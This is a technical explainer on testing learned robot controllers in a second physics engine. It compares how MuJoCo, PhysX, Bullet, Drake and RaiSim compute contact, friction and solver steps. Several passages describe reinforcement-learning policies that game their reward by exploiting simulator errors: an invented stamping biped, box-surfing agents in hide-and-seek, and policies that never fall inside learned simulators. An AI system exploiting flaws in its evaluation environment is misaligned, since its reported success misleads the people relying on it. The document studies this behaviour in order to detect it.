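# Testing robot policies across different physics engines

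## How a policy comes to depend on its physics engine

A robot controller trained in simulation can come to rely on the errors of its simulator. Researchers check for this with cross-engine validation. Before the controller moves a real machine, they run it in a second simulator that computes contact, friction and motion differently, and see whether it still does its job.

A *physics engine*, such as MuJoCo, PhysX, Bullet or Drake, is software that computes how bodies move and touch in short time steps. A *simulator* wraps one or more engines and adds robot models, sensors and tasks. A *policy* is the robot's controller, a learned function that turns observations such as joint angles or camera images into motor commands.

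Policies learn in simulation because trial and error takes more practice than most physical robots could withstand. In *Humanoid-Gym*, Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) trained two-legged robots by running 8,192 simulated copies in parallel. Each batch of training data held 24 control steps from every copy, or about 33 minutes of robot time at 100 control steps per second. A policy trained this way usually performs worse on the physical robot than in simulation, and this difference is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

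### What an engine computes in one time step

An engine keeps a list of joint positions $q$ and velocities $v$, and each step turns that list into the one that holds a few milliseconds later. MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a chapter of that engine's manual, splits the work in two: compute the acceleration at the present instant, then integrate, which means carrying velocity and position forward over the time step. The acceleration comes from the equation of motion, which MuJoCo's *Computation* gives as

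$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

Here $M$ is the robot's inertia and $\dot{v}$ the acceleration. The term $c$ collects gravity and the forces that come from rotation, $\tau$ is the force from motors, springs and dampers, and $f$ is the force at contacts and other constraints. The matrix $J$ converts between motion at the joints and motion at the contact points. In outline, the engine works through the equation in this order:

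1. From the joint positions it computes where every body is and how the mass is spread.
2. Collision detection lists the points where two bodies touch or overlap.
3. The engine adds up gravity, springs, dampers and motor forces. The policy's command enters here.
4. The contact solver computes $f$, the forces that keep touching bodies from passing through each other and that resist sliding.
5. The integrator advances the state. In the simplest scheme, with time step $h$, the new velocity is $v + h\dot{v}$ and the new position is $q$ plus $h$ times the new velocity.

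In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026) finds that all rigid-body engines go through much the same stages but implement them differently. These differences matter most in the contact solver. The MuJoCo manual describes the constraint force as the hard part of the computation, and it treats MuJoCo's method and the main rival family of methods as two different approximations to physical reality. Advancing the simulation in discrete time steps is also an approximation. A foot that comes down at 1 metre per second moves 5 mm in a 5-millisecond step, so it can already be below the floor when contact begins.

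### How training finds the errors that pay

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it collects as much reward as possible. The designer writes a formula for the reward $r_t$ at each step. In *Humanoid-Gym* it grows when the robot matches a commanded speed, stays upright and places its feet in rhythm, and it shrinks with energy use, jerky commands and hard footfalls. Training maximises the expected sum

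$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ (0.994 in this case) makes near rewards count for slightly more than distant ones. Gu and colleagues use an algorithm known as proximal policy optimization, which repeats one cycle many times over. It runs the current policy, estimates for each action how much more reward followed than expected, and makes the better actions more likely. A clipping rule takes away the incentive to push an action's probability outside 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value in a single update.

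The engine supplies the consequences of every action in that cycle. Nothing in $J$ separates speed that comes from a good push-off from speed that comes from a fault in the contact solver. Suppose the score of a policy $\pi$ in engine A is

$$J_A(\pi) = J_R(\pi) + e_A(\pi)$$

where $J_R$ is the score the policy would get on the real robot and $e_A$ is whatever the simulation gets wrong about that particular policy. Training raises the sum. A mediocre behaviour with a large positive error therefore beats a sound behaviour with an error near zero. And even if the errors average out to nothing across all possible policies, they will tend not to for the policy that comes out of training, because training picked that policy partly for its error.

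In an invented example, a simulated biped is rewarded for forward speed, and its engine lets a fast foot sink 5 mm into the floor and then pushes it out slightly faster than it went in. Each stamp adds a little energy that the motors didn't supply, say 0.3 joules, so ten stamps a second add 3 watts. Early in training, a few copies of the robot stamp by chance, travel a bit further and earn more reward, so the next update makes stamping more likely. The robot ends up moving with rapid, shallow stamps and scoring very well, but on a real floor stamping would only use up energy. An *engine-specific exploit* like this is behaviour that earns reward only because of an error or approximation in the training engine.

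The best-known case of agents exploiting their physics engine involves no robot. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a 2020 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo world of movable boxes, ramps and walls. After the designers fixed one bug, the agents found others, and eventually the seekers surfed on boxes to get past the hiders' forts. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot platform for reinforcement learning research, reports that policies exploited the simulator's inaccuracies in the project's early attempts to transfer them from simulation to the robot.

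*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a paper on a robotic fish, suggests that such errors lie outside the range of motions used to fit the simulator's coefficients. A low-fidelity simulator is accurate roughly within that range, and an unconstrained policy can gain reward by leaving it, since "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The paper notes that its experiments do not prove this explanation. It limited the swimming motions that the policy could command, to keep the fish where the simulator was trustworthy.

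The most extreme results come from learned simulators, in this case neural networks trained on recordings to predict a four-legged robot's motion. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined policies that had trained inside several such networks. In the networks' predictions, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The 10,000 rows of recordings contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. A hand-written engine applies gravity whatever the robot does, so there is no reason to expect exploits on that scale from one, but training still pushes policies to exploit the engine's errors.

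Most dependence on an engine is probably less dramatic than box surfing. A gait might time its push-off to the moment a foot starts to slip in the training engine. The gait looks normal on video and works until the policy runs in an engine that computes friction differently.

The standard countermeasure within a single engine is *domain randomization*, which varies parameters such as friction and mass during training so that the policy tolerates a range of values. Gu and colleagues draw the friction coefficient from between 0.1 and 2.0, vary the payload by several kilograms either way, and delay signals by up to 10 milliseconds. This changes the parameters but not the equations or the solver, so it will eliminate a gait that needs a friction coefficient of exactly 0.8 but might not eliminate the stamping biped's gait if the engine pushes a sunken foot out too fast at every level of friction.

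### The basic test

Running the policy in another engine changes what randomization leaves fixed. Researchers train the policy in one engine, the *training engine*, and then freeze it so that it stops learning. They run it in a second engine, the *test engine*, on the same robot and task, and compare the scores. Researchers usually call this *sim-to-sim transfer*. Gu and colleagues train in Isaac Gym, which runs thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor (GPU), and test in MuJoCo, which they consider slower but more accurate.

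In engine B the policy scores $J_R + e_B$. Training in engine A favoured a high $e_A$ but had no access to $e_B$, so unless the two engines have similar errors, $e_B$ is not especially likely to raise the policy's score. Exploiting an artefact of A should therefore stop raising the score in B, while a skill that relies on real mechanics should keep most of its score. Machine-learning researchers hold back part of their data for the same reason. As with held-out data, the check becomes less reliable if a team keeps adjusting its training until the score in B looks good, because the team is then training on B.

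The two runs should have the same success rate over many episodes, but they need not follow the same path. According to the MuJoCo manual, any numerical difference, however small, becomes significant as the simulation runs on, especially where there is contact. Even two versions of MuJoCo will probably produce different motion from the same starting state and commands. But a policy responds to what it observes, so a sound one can correct for small deviations and still complete the task.

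The comparison also requires keeping everything except the engine the same. *PhySA* (2026), a study of rewards for smooth humanoid walking, moved its policy from MuJoCo to Isaac Lab with the same task specification and robot body. The gain in smoothness disappeared, and the remaining difference of −2.2% was within noise. A second experiment changed both the simulator and the robot, and the paper acknowledges that its results could not be attributed to either change alone. The first experiment also illustrates that a policy can lose one refinement in a new engine without losing the whole skill, which a pass-or-fail score would hide.

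Crossing the result in B with what later happens on the robot gives four outcomes:

| | Works on the robot | Fails on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in B** | Correct clearance: the skill is probably sound | Missed fault: A and B share an error, or the cause is something neither simulation includes |
| **Fails in B** | False alarm: B models this task worse than A does, or the copy of the robot in B contains a mistake | Correct warning, although the robot may fail for some other reason |

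A team that has run only the simulations knows how its policy did in each engine but has to guess whether it will work on the robot. Missed faults are also easier to notice than false alarms, because they show up on the hardware, sometimes expensively. A team discovers a false alarm only if it tries a failed policy on the robot anyway, so a laboratory that discards every policy that fails in B will never find out how many of them would have worked.

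The main reason to run B first is that it is safer and easier than testing on a physical robot. One of the robots that Gu and colleagues used stands 1.65 metres tall, and a machine of that size can break itself or hurt a bystander when it falls. A fall in simulation does no damage. Researchers can also start each simulated episode from a state of their choosing, read every contact force, and replay a failure, none of which they can do with a physical robot. In MuJoCo, a saved state always leads to the same next state on one version of the software and one type of computer. Gu and colleagues also point out that sim-to-sim transfer lets people without a robot test policies.

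### Engines and simulators in late 2026

The test requires two engines that differ, and product names have become a poor guide to whether they do. Much of the confusion comes from changes at NVIDIA, whose PhysX engine simulates the physics in Isaac Gym. According to Abuelsamen, Isaac Gym reproduced a well-known result, a robot hand turning a cube, in under an hour on one GPU, while the original took 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Isaac Gym* page now labels Isaac Gym deprecated and unsupported, and directs users to Isaac Lab, a robot-learning framework built on the company's general simulator, Isaac Sim. According to NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* page, Isaac Lab also replaces three older frameworks, IsaacGymEnvs, OmniIsaacGymEnvs and Orbit.

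Newton is a new open-source engine that runs on GPUs and offers several solvers through one interface. Version 1.0 came out at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2026, as the company announced in *Newton adds contact rich manipulation and locomotion capabilities for industrial robotics*. Isaac Lab 3.0, the latest release according to Docca (2026) in *Practice Makes Precise*, lets users switch between PhysX and Newton. According to Isaac Lab's migration guide, the user's code names a generic robot object, and the framework loads the version for the chosen engine. Isaac Sim can also use Newton, but PhysX remains the default in NVIDIA's *Release notes* from autumn 2026.

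MuJoCo belongs to Google DeepMind and comes in several versions. The original runs on ordinary processors. MJX runs the solver on GPUs using the numerical library JAX. MuJoCo Warp is built for NVIDIA hardware, and NVIDIA's *Newton Physics* page describes it as a key solver inside Newton.

Bullet is older and still in use. The racing policy in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) learned to drive in AutoVRL, a simulator built on Bullet, before it ran on a scaled car. Drake is a robotics toolbox with its own engine and contact solver. Genesis combines a rigid-body solver with solvers for soft materials and fluids. The Gazebo and PyBullet entries in the table below follow *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (Kaup, Wolff and colleagues, 2024).

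| Simulator or framework | Physics underneath |
|---|---|
| Isaac Gym (unsupported) | PhysX |
| Isaac Sim | PhysX by default, Newton as an option |
| Isaac Lab 3.0 | PhysX or Newton |
| SAPIEN | PhysX |
| MuJoCo Playground | MuJoCo, through MJX |
| PyBullet, AutoVRL | Bullet |
| Gazebo | ODE, Bullet, Simbody or DART |
| Genesis | Its own solvers |

Moving from Isaac Gym to Isaac Lab may only mean moving between two generations of PhysX. A policy trained in Isaac Lab on Newton may already have trained on MuJoCo's contact model, because one of Newton's solvers is a wrapper around MuJoCo Warp, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page. In that case, testing the policy in MuJoCo would look like a change of engine but leave the treatment of contact largely the same. Abuelsamen writes that a simulator's name no longer identifies its physics, and asks researchers to report the engine and solver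 along with the framework.

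## How engines compute contact and motion differently

Physics engines usually compute similar motion for a robot in mid-air, because that motion follows a well-understood equation. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet et al., 2023) treats the algorithms for this case as established. The results differ more once a foot lands or a finger closes on an object, because engines use different rules to compute the contact force. Three laws describe ideal rigid contact, but satisfying all three at once is slow and sometimes impossible, so most engines relax at least one.

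### Three laws of rigid contact

At a point where a foot may touch the floor, the gap between the two is $\phi$, which is negative if they overlap. The contact force has a part $f_n$ that pushes the two bodies apart and a part $f_t$ that acts along the surface. The contact point separates from the floor at speed $u_n$ and slips along it with velocity $u_t$.

Signorini's condition covers the push:

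$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad f_n \ge 0, \qquad \phi\, f_n = 0$$

The contact condition requires that the bodies do not overlap, that the floor can push but not pull, and that it pushes only where the gap is zero. An engine that advances time in steps of length $h$ usually applies this condition to the gap at the end of the step, which is roughly $\phi + h u_n$.

Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed multiple of the push:

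$$\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n$$

With a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.8 and a force of 100 newtons pressing down on the floor, the floor can resist sideways motion with up to 80 newtons in any direction. The permitted forces fill a round cone when plotted in three dimensions.

The maximum dissipation principle fixes the direction of friction once the foot slides. Friction removes as much energy as Coulomb's law permits, so it has its full strength and points straight against the slip:

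$$f_t = -\mu f_n \frac{u_t}{\|u_t\|} \qquad \text{if } u_t \neq 0$$

Under these laws, each contact separates, sticks or slides, and the engine must compute which. A humanoid standing on two feet, with four contact points per foot, has $3^8$, or 6,561, possible combinations, and the force at any one point changes the velocities at the others. This is called a nonlinear complementarity problem because it involves pairs of quantities, such as the gap between two bodies and the force pushing them apart, of which at least one must be zero. According to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026), no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve the problem in a reasonable (polynomial) time. The problem may also have no solution, or several.

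Le Lidec and colleagues checked the main formulations against the three laws. The table adds engines that use each one.

| Formulation | Signorini | Coulomb | Maximum dissipation | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Kept | Relaxed | Relaxed | ODE, PhysX, some versions of Bullet |
| Cone complementarity | Relaxed | Kept | Kept | MuJoCo, Drake |
| RaiSim's method | Kept | Kept | Relaxed | RaiSim |
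| Full nonlinear problem | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dojo, Kamino |

ODE is one of the oldest open-source engines, and RaiSim is a closed-source engine known for its use with four-legged robots. Dojo is a research engine, and Kamino is one of the solvers in Newton. MuJoCo and Drake also make contacts slightly soft, so they depart further from the first two laws. Even the last row is an idealisation, and engines of every type miss features of real impacts.

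### Friction pyramids in ODE, PhysX and Bullet

The linear complementarity problem, or LCP, replaces the round friction cone with a pyramid, typically one with four sides. The engine no longer limits the length of the friction force. It limits the two components separately:

$$|f_x| \le \mu f_n, \qquad |f_y| \le \mu f_n$$

This gives a standard problem with solution methods dating from the 1960s, but it makes friction depend on direction. The limit is still $\mu f_n$ along the $x$ axis, but along the diagonal both components can reach their limits together, which makes the total force $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 41% too strong.

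The friction force also points in the wrong direction. Suppose a block slides at 30 degrees to the $x$ axis. It moves faster in $x$ than in $y$, but the pyramid model slows both components equally, so the $y$ motion stops first and the path bends towards the $x$ axis. Le Lidec and colleagues saw such a bend when they launched a simulated cube in a straight line across a flat plane. Adding more sides to the pyramid reduces the error but slows the computation.

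A policy trained with a friction pyramid could learn to push off along the diagonals, where friction can exceed the limit set by $\mu$. The same gait would slip in an engine with a round cone. The size of this advantage depends on the implementation, because an engine that rotates the pyramid to follow the slip direction removes most of it.

Bullet's friction model also depends on the version. Le Lidec and colleagues grouped Bullet with ODE and PhysX. A year later, Carpentier, Le Lidec and Montaut (2024) wrote in *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* that recent versions of Bullet use the full round friction cone. Beker and colleagues list Bullet under two formulations, and warn that their table shows only the nearest match for each engine because all of them have custom contact code. Anyone who needs to know whether Bullet's friction depends on direction should test it, for instance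 by sliding a block at several angles.

### Convex relaxation in MuJoCo and Drake

MuJoCo and Drake start from the cone complementarity problem, or CCP. It keeps the round cone and leaves out one term of the exact equations, called the de Saxcé correction. That omission turns the task into a convex optimisation problem, which has no false minima for an algorithm to get stuck in:

$$\min_{f \,\in\, \text{cones}} \ \tfrac{1}{2} f^{T} G f + g^{T} f$$

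The matrix $G$ describes how a push at each contact changes the velocities at every contact, and $g$ contains the velocities the contact points would have without any contact force. Except in odd cases, such as a body wedged between two walls, exactly one motion results, and standard methods find it reliably.

The missing term matters only when a contact slides. In the exact problem, a sliding foot stays on the floor. In the relaxed problem it has to satisfy

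$$\frac{\phi}{h} + u_n = \mu \|u_t\|$$

so it ends the step at a height of $h \mu \|u_t\|$, still carrying load. For a foot that slips at 1 metre per second with $\mu = 0.8$, the height is 4 mm at a time step of 5 milliseconds and 0.8 mm at 1 millisecond. This is *force at a distance*. When Le Lidec and colleagues slid their cube under the relaxed law, it bounced, and its energy departed clearly from the analytical solution. They note that roboticists still disagree about whether the effect is serious enough to matter.

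Smaller steps shrink the height, but they may not remove it. In Drake, as Abuelsamen points out, some gliding remains however short the step.

The relaxed law lets the floor's push do positive work on a sliding foot, which a flat, stationary floor cannot do. A gait that skids could therefore gain a little lift that such a floor would not provide, while a foot that sticks does not. I expect the error to matter most in tasks with fast, deliberate sliding, such as skating or pushing boxes.

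By default, MuJoCo replaces the round friction cone with a pyramid, so a user who wants friction to be the same in every direction has to select the elliptic cone. Two MuJoCo experiments can therefore use different friction laws.

### A block resting on the floor

MuJoCo and Drake also both soften their contacts. With rigid contacts, the equations can't determine how a robot's weight is divided among several contact points, because many divisions satisfy them. Softening makes the forces unique, but loaded bodies must then overlap slightly. The two engines set the amount of overlap differently, and the difference is visible even in a block at rest.

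Let $x$ be the depth of the overlap and $\dot{x}$ the speed at which it grows. Drake's convex solver treats the contact as a spring and damper that can only push:

$$f_n = \max\big(0,\; k\,(x + \tau_d\, \dot{x})\big)$$

The stiffness $k$ is in newtons per metre, and $\tau_d$ is a time that sets the damping. Drake also offers a nonlinear damping law, which gives the same result for a block at rest. There $\dot{x}$ is zero and the push equals the weight $mg$, so

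$$x = \frac{mg}{k}$$

MuJoCo sets a target for acceleration instead of force. In the direction of separation, for a single contact, its law is

$$a = (1-d)\,a_0 + d\,a_{\text{ref}}, \qquad a_{\text{ref}} = b\,\dot{x} + \kappa\, x$$

Here $a_0$ is the acceleration that the block would have without contact, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the acceleration that would push it out of the floor smoothly. The number $d$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the contact harder. At rest $a$ is zero and $a_0$ is $-g$, which gives

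$$x = \frac{(1-d)\,g}{d\,\kappa}$$

The mass cancels out because MuJoCo adjusts the softness of each contact to the inertia of the touching bodies, making the floor contact stiffer for a heavier block.

The figures below assume that the block touches the floor at one point, without friction. In Drake, a 10-kilogram block sinks by 1 mm at a stiffness of $k = 98{,}100$ newtons per metre. Drake also allows 1 mm of overlap by default when it has to estimate a stiffness. In MuJoCo, the manual's default time constant is $T = 0.02$ seconds with critical damping, and $d$ rises from 0.9 to $d_{\max} = 0.95$ over the first millimetre of overlap. The manual defines $\kappa$ as $d/(d_{\max}^2 T^2)$. Solving for $x$ and $d$ together gives $d \approx 0.913$ and an overlap of 0.37 mm.

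| Mass of the block | Overlap in Drake | Overlap in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.1 mm | 0.37 mm |
| 10 kg | 1 mm | 0.37 mm |
| 50 kg | 5 mm | 0.37 mm |

The MuJoCo column is only roughly constant in practice, since the number of contact points and the geometry also affect the result. Le Lidec and colleagues criticise MuJoCo's softness as a numerical device with no physical basis, and consider Drake's setting more physical because the user can base it on the material. A real rubber foot does sink further under a heavier load, but Drake's figure can be no more accurate than the stiffness the user enters.

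Half a millimetre of overlap will probably not affect a walking policy. A policy that inserts a peg into a hole with a clearance of 0.2 mm might depend on that overlap, especially if it trained in MuJoCo with tools of different weights that all sank to the same depth. Published overlap figures don't help much in judging this. Abuelsamen found that they come from dropped humanoids, small falling shapes and calculations for a point mass, so they can't be compared. None of the 113 methods in the survey comes with a figure for a fingertip loaded by a grasp.

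The same softness causes *slow slip*, or creep. Along the surface, MuJoCo's $a_{\text{ref}}$ contains damping but no spring, so a contact that is perfectly still produces no friction at all. It has to slide a little to resist a load. Setting $a$ to zero again gives the steady speed:

$$\|u_t\| = \frac{(1-d)\,a_t}{d\,b}, \qquad b = \frac{2}{d_{\max} T} \approx 105 \text{ per second}$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration that gravity would cause along the surface. On a 10-degree slope, a block on one contact with the elliptic cone creeps downhill at about 1.5 mm per second, or 15 mm in a ten-second episode. It should not move at all. Beker and colleagues give the example of a pen between two fingers, which slides down however hard the fingers press.

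Creep gives an advantage to policies that keep correcting their grip over policies that close the hand once and wait. It can also cause a false alarm in cross-engine testing, since a firm, motionless grasp learned in an engine with true static friction may lose the object in MuJoCo even though it would have worked on the real robot. Testers can check for this with MuJoCo settings that reduce creep before they attribute the failure to the policy.

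### How engines separate overlapping bodies

Discrete time steps cause overlaps in engines with hard contact too, and the engine then has to push the foot back out. If the engine applied Signorini's condition literally, it would remove the whole overlap in one step, at a speed of $x/h$, where $x$ is the overlap depth and $h$ is the time step. With a 5 ms step, a foot 5 mm deep would leave the floor at 1 m/s.

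ODE and Bullet avoid this by correcting only a fraction $\alpha$, called the error reduction parameter, of the overlap in each step. The exit speed is $\alpha x/h$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the same foot leaves at 0.2 metres per second, and the overlap shrinks to 80%, 64% and 51% of its original depth over the next three steps. PhysX lets users cap the separation speed directly.

If the correction is added to the body's ordinary velocity, the body keeps that speed after it leaves the floor, so the sudden separation of overlapping bodies adds energy. A 0.6-kilogram foot that leaves at 1 metre per second has 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, as much as the imaginary stamping biped gained from each stamp. Policies could gain energy in the same way by jamming a finger into an object or slamming a foot into the ground. Jumping and throwing tasks are the obvious places to look for this, because a short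 burst of extra speed earns a lot of reward in them.

### RaiSim's contact-by-contact method

RaiSim's method aims to stop sliding bodies from floating as they do under the convex relaxation. It visits the contacts one at a time and holds the forces at all the others fixed. At each contact it works through three cases:

1. If the point would move away from the floor without any force, the force is zero.
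2. Otherwise, the method computes the force that would stop the point completely. If that force lies inside the friction cone, the contact sticks.
3. If the force lies outside the cone, the contact slides. The method then considers only forces on the cone that leave the normal velocity at zero. These form an ellipse, and a bisection search along it finds the best one.

The method repeats these sweeps until the forces settle. The third step restores Signorini's condition, so a sliding foot stays on the ground. But Le Lidec and colleagues show that whenever a push along the normal also moves the contact point sideways, as it usually does on a jointed leg, the chosen friction force doesn't point exactly against the slip. Friction then removes less energy than it should. In their dragging test, the cube slid faster under RaiSim's law than under the exact one.

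A policy could exploit this by skidding, because each skid loses less energy than it would on a floor that obeys the principle. The solver can also sort a contact into the wrong case, because it relies on estimated forces at the other contacts, and its sweeps may then fail to converge. RaiSim's code is closed, so Le Lidec and colleagues studied their own reimplementation, though one of RaiSim's developers gave them details of the algorithm.

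### Solvers that stop before the answer

A contact model defines the conditions that contact forces should satisfy. The solver is the algorithm that computes those forces, and it may stop before reaching an exact solution. Abuelsamen makes this distinction for PhysX, whose model belongs to the linear complementarity problem (LCP) family because it uses a friction pyramid, although its solver does not solve the LCP exactly.

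PhysX and Bullet mostly use versions of projected Gauss-Seidel, which, like RaiSim's method, sweeps through the contacts one by one. At each contact, it adjusts the force to correct the current error, then moves the result back into the permitted range. Each adjustment disturbs the neighbouring contacts, so the method needs many sweeps, but real-time programs and large training runs usually use a fixed number, often fewer than ten.

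A stack of two blocks shows when that is too few. Put a block of mass $M$ on a lighter one of mass $m$, and start with all forces at zero. A little algebra shows that every sweep multiplies the error in the force between the blocks by

$$\frac{M}{M+m}$$

If the two blocks have equal masses, each sweep halves the error, and only 0.1% of the required force is missing after ten sweeps. If the upper block is ten times heavier than the lower one, 39% is missing after ten sweeps. If it is a hundred times heavier, 91% is missing, and the upper block sinks into the lower one.

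Engines reduce the problem by starting each time step from the forces of the previous step. This helps a stack at rest, which then recovers within a few steps, more than it helps with a sudden impact. Le Lidec and colleagues tested an extreme case, a 1,000-kilogram cube on a 1-gram cube. The methods that handle one contact at a time, including RaiSim's, could not solve it within 10,000 sweeps, but methods that handle all contacts together could.

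PhysX's newer solver, temporal Gauss-Seidel, divides each time step into smaller parts and spreads its iterations over them. Users set separate iteration counts for positions and velocities, so two teams that both report "PhysX" may have trained on noticeably different contact. Stopping the solver early tends to make hard contact look soft, so policies that land heavily or lift heavy tools with light fingers may succeed in simulation when they should fail. Outright defects, such as false contacts in PhysX, are a separate problem from stopping too early.

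MuJoCo and Drake normally use Newton's method, which updates the whole robot at once and accounts for how the contacts affect one another. Each iteration takes more computation, but a few are usually enough. MuJoCo also offers Gauss-Seidel on CPUs. According to Abuelsamen, MuJoCo Warp supports neither Gauss-Seidel nor the extra pass that MuJoCo provides to reduce slip.

The solver also determines which contact forces the simulator reports. When a box rests on four corners, many combinations of forces produce the same motion. Contact-by-contact methods tend to return combinations in which the corners pull against each other sideways, as if stretching the box. These sideways forces cancel, so they don't move the box, but a policy that reads simulated force sensors or loses reward for high contact forces would learn from values that depend on the solver. Beker and colleagues add that the starting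 guess and the order of the sweeps can change the result. A policy with force inputs may therefore fail in a second engine even when both engines predict the same motion.

### Time steps, integrators and joints

Most robotics engines use a fixed time step and handle all the impacts within it together, without searching for the exact moment when, for example, a foot lands. They usually use semi-implicit Euler, the simple scheme described earlier that updates velocity before position. More elaborate integrators handle stiff springs better and allow longer steps. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that these integrators help less at contacts because velocity jumps there, while high-order formulas assume it changes smoothly.

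Stiff contacts put their own limit on the step. If an engine computed Drake's spring force from the old position, without damping, semi-implicit Euler would become unstable above a step of

$$h = 2\sqrt{m/k}$$

That is about 6 milliseconds for a 1-kilogram body and 0.6 milliseconds for a 10-gram fingertip at the stiffness used above. Drake and MuJoCo avoid this by solving for the force and the resulting motion together.

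Le Lidec and colleagues tested how step size affects each contact law by dragging a 1-kilogram cube across a plane with a steadily growing force and comparing longer steps with a reference run at 0.01 milliseconds. The energy stayed nearly the same across step sizes under the exact law and RaiSim's law. It changed most under the convex relaxation, because the cube floats at a height proportional to the step. A team that trains in one engine at 5 milliseconds and tests in another at 1 millisecond has therefore changed both the engine and the step size, and should also run the training engine at 1 millisecond before interpreting the result.

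Engines represent joints in two ways. In *minimal coordinates*, the engine stores only the joint angles and the position and orientation of the base, so the links cannot separate at the joints. MuJoCo has always worked this way. In *maximal coordinates*, the engine stores the position and orientation of every link and adds forces that hold the joints together, as ODE and early versions of Bullet did. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has 18 degrees of freedom in minimal coordinates. In maximal coordinates, its 13 bodies have 78, and the solver must enforce 60 joint constraints at every step.

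An inaccurate solution lets the links drift apart or pass their limits, which in effect gives the robot slightly elastic legs. A policy rewarded for longer strides could use that extra reach. Maximal coordinates have an advantage for closed loops, however, such as an ankle driven by two parallel rods, because the engine treats the joint that closes the loop like any other. Tsounis, Grandia and Bächer (2025) chose them for this reason when comparing solvers on complex mechanisms in *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops*. They warn that in such systems the computed joint forces can change erratically between steps even when the robot has barely moved. Minimal coordinates need an added constraint to close the loop, and in MuJoCo that constraint is soft.

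### Side-by-side comparisons since 2015

Erez, Tassa and Todorov published the best-known early comparison in 2015. They built the same four scenes in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX: a planar chain, a humanoid, a robot arm with a grasping hand, and a pile of 27 falling capsules. They could not assume any engine was correct, so they compared each engine's motion at longer time steps with its own motion at a very short one. MuJoCo did best on the robot scenes. The game engines did best on the capsules, but none of them was clearly better than the others.

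The engines differed most in the grasping scene. Abuelsamen describes an arm and hand that had 35 degrees of freedom, with fixed springs and dampers closing the hand around a capsule. The test measured the longest time step at which each of four engines still kept the capsule in the hand. These steps ranged from tens of microseconds to milliseconds, a factor of 500, and MuJoCo tolerated the longest.

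That result calls for caution, partly because MuJoCo's developers ran the comparison, as they disclosed, and left open whether better tuning would have helped the game engines. All the models used simple shapes and hinges. The comparison also measured each engine's self-consistency, which does not guarantee accuracy. Bullet and PhysX have changed a great deal since, so the 2015 ranking is no guide to choosing an engine today.

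SimBenchmark has a similar conflict of interest, because developers of RaiSim published it in 2018 to compare their engine with Bullet, ODE, MuJoCo and DART, another open-source engine. Its tests include rolling and bouncing objects, and checks on whether a simulated four-legged robot conserves energy and momentum. These tests have known correct answers, so they are better evidence of accuracy than an engine's consistency with its own results, but they involve much simpler motion than a learned gait.

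Le Lidec and colleagues instead reimplemented the main contact methods in one program. All the methods shared the same collision detection and the same equations for the robot, so any difference in results had to come from the contact law or the solver. However, the results describe the methods and may not match the original engines in detail. The Drake version, for instance, lacked one of the routines that make the original fast.

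The last experiment simulated a four-legged robot, Solo-12, under a controller that continuously replans the robot's motion. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the feet mostly did not slip, and the contact method hardly affected the robot's speed. On ground with bumps of about 10 cm and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the robot's speed under RaiSim's law and under the convex relaxation soon diverged from its speed under the exact law. Gauss-Seidel applied to the exact law also sometimes failed to converge on this ground.

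The controller in that experiment was not a learned policy and could correct its plan many times a second, but the result still bears directly on how to test learned policies. A gait tried only on flat ground with good grip may pass in every engine, because the engines' contact laws are nearly the same when nothing slips. A useful test in a second engine has to include slippery ground, rough terrain or deliberate sliding, where the engines make different errors. Grasping is harder still because, as Abuelsamen explains, a hand holds an object through many simultaneous contacts, nearly all of them close to slipping, and the object is usually much lighter than the hand.

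## Running the same policy in a second engine

A policy can fail in a second engine for reasons that have nothing to do with contact. The copy of the robot may be too heavy, its motors too weak, or its joints listed in a different order. According to *AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA workflow for training humanoid robots, moving a policy by hand introduces silent bugs. Testers therefore have to give both engines the same robot, controller and task, and confirm that they match with *parity checks*, before comparing scores. Teams that use several simulators, as *PolySim* (2025) does for humanoid control, have to repeat this work for each one.

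### The robot model

Robot models commonly come in three file formats. URDF (Unified Robot Description Format) lists a robot's rigid links and the joints between them, and most tools can read it. MJCF is MuJoCo's own format, and NVIDIA's simulators use USD (Universal Scene Description). The formats hold different information, so converting a model can change the robot. Enactic notes that its MuJoCo version of the OpenArm robot arm sets the off-diagonal inertias to zero. These terms describe how rotation about one axis disturbs rotation about another, so without them a fast arm moves slightly differently.

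Other properties are missing from the original file, so someone has to supply them. The tool onshape-to-robot, which turns computer-aided designs into robot models, lets the user enter each joint's armature, damping, dry friction, controller gains and force limits. MuJoCo sets armature, damping and dry friction to zero unless the user specifies them.

The two models may have different joints. A training model often replaces a closed linkage, such as two rods driving an ankle, with a simple hinge. The MuJoCo model in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) includes the full linkages, so the software has to convert targets for the simplified joints into targets for the real ones.

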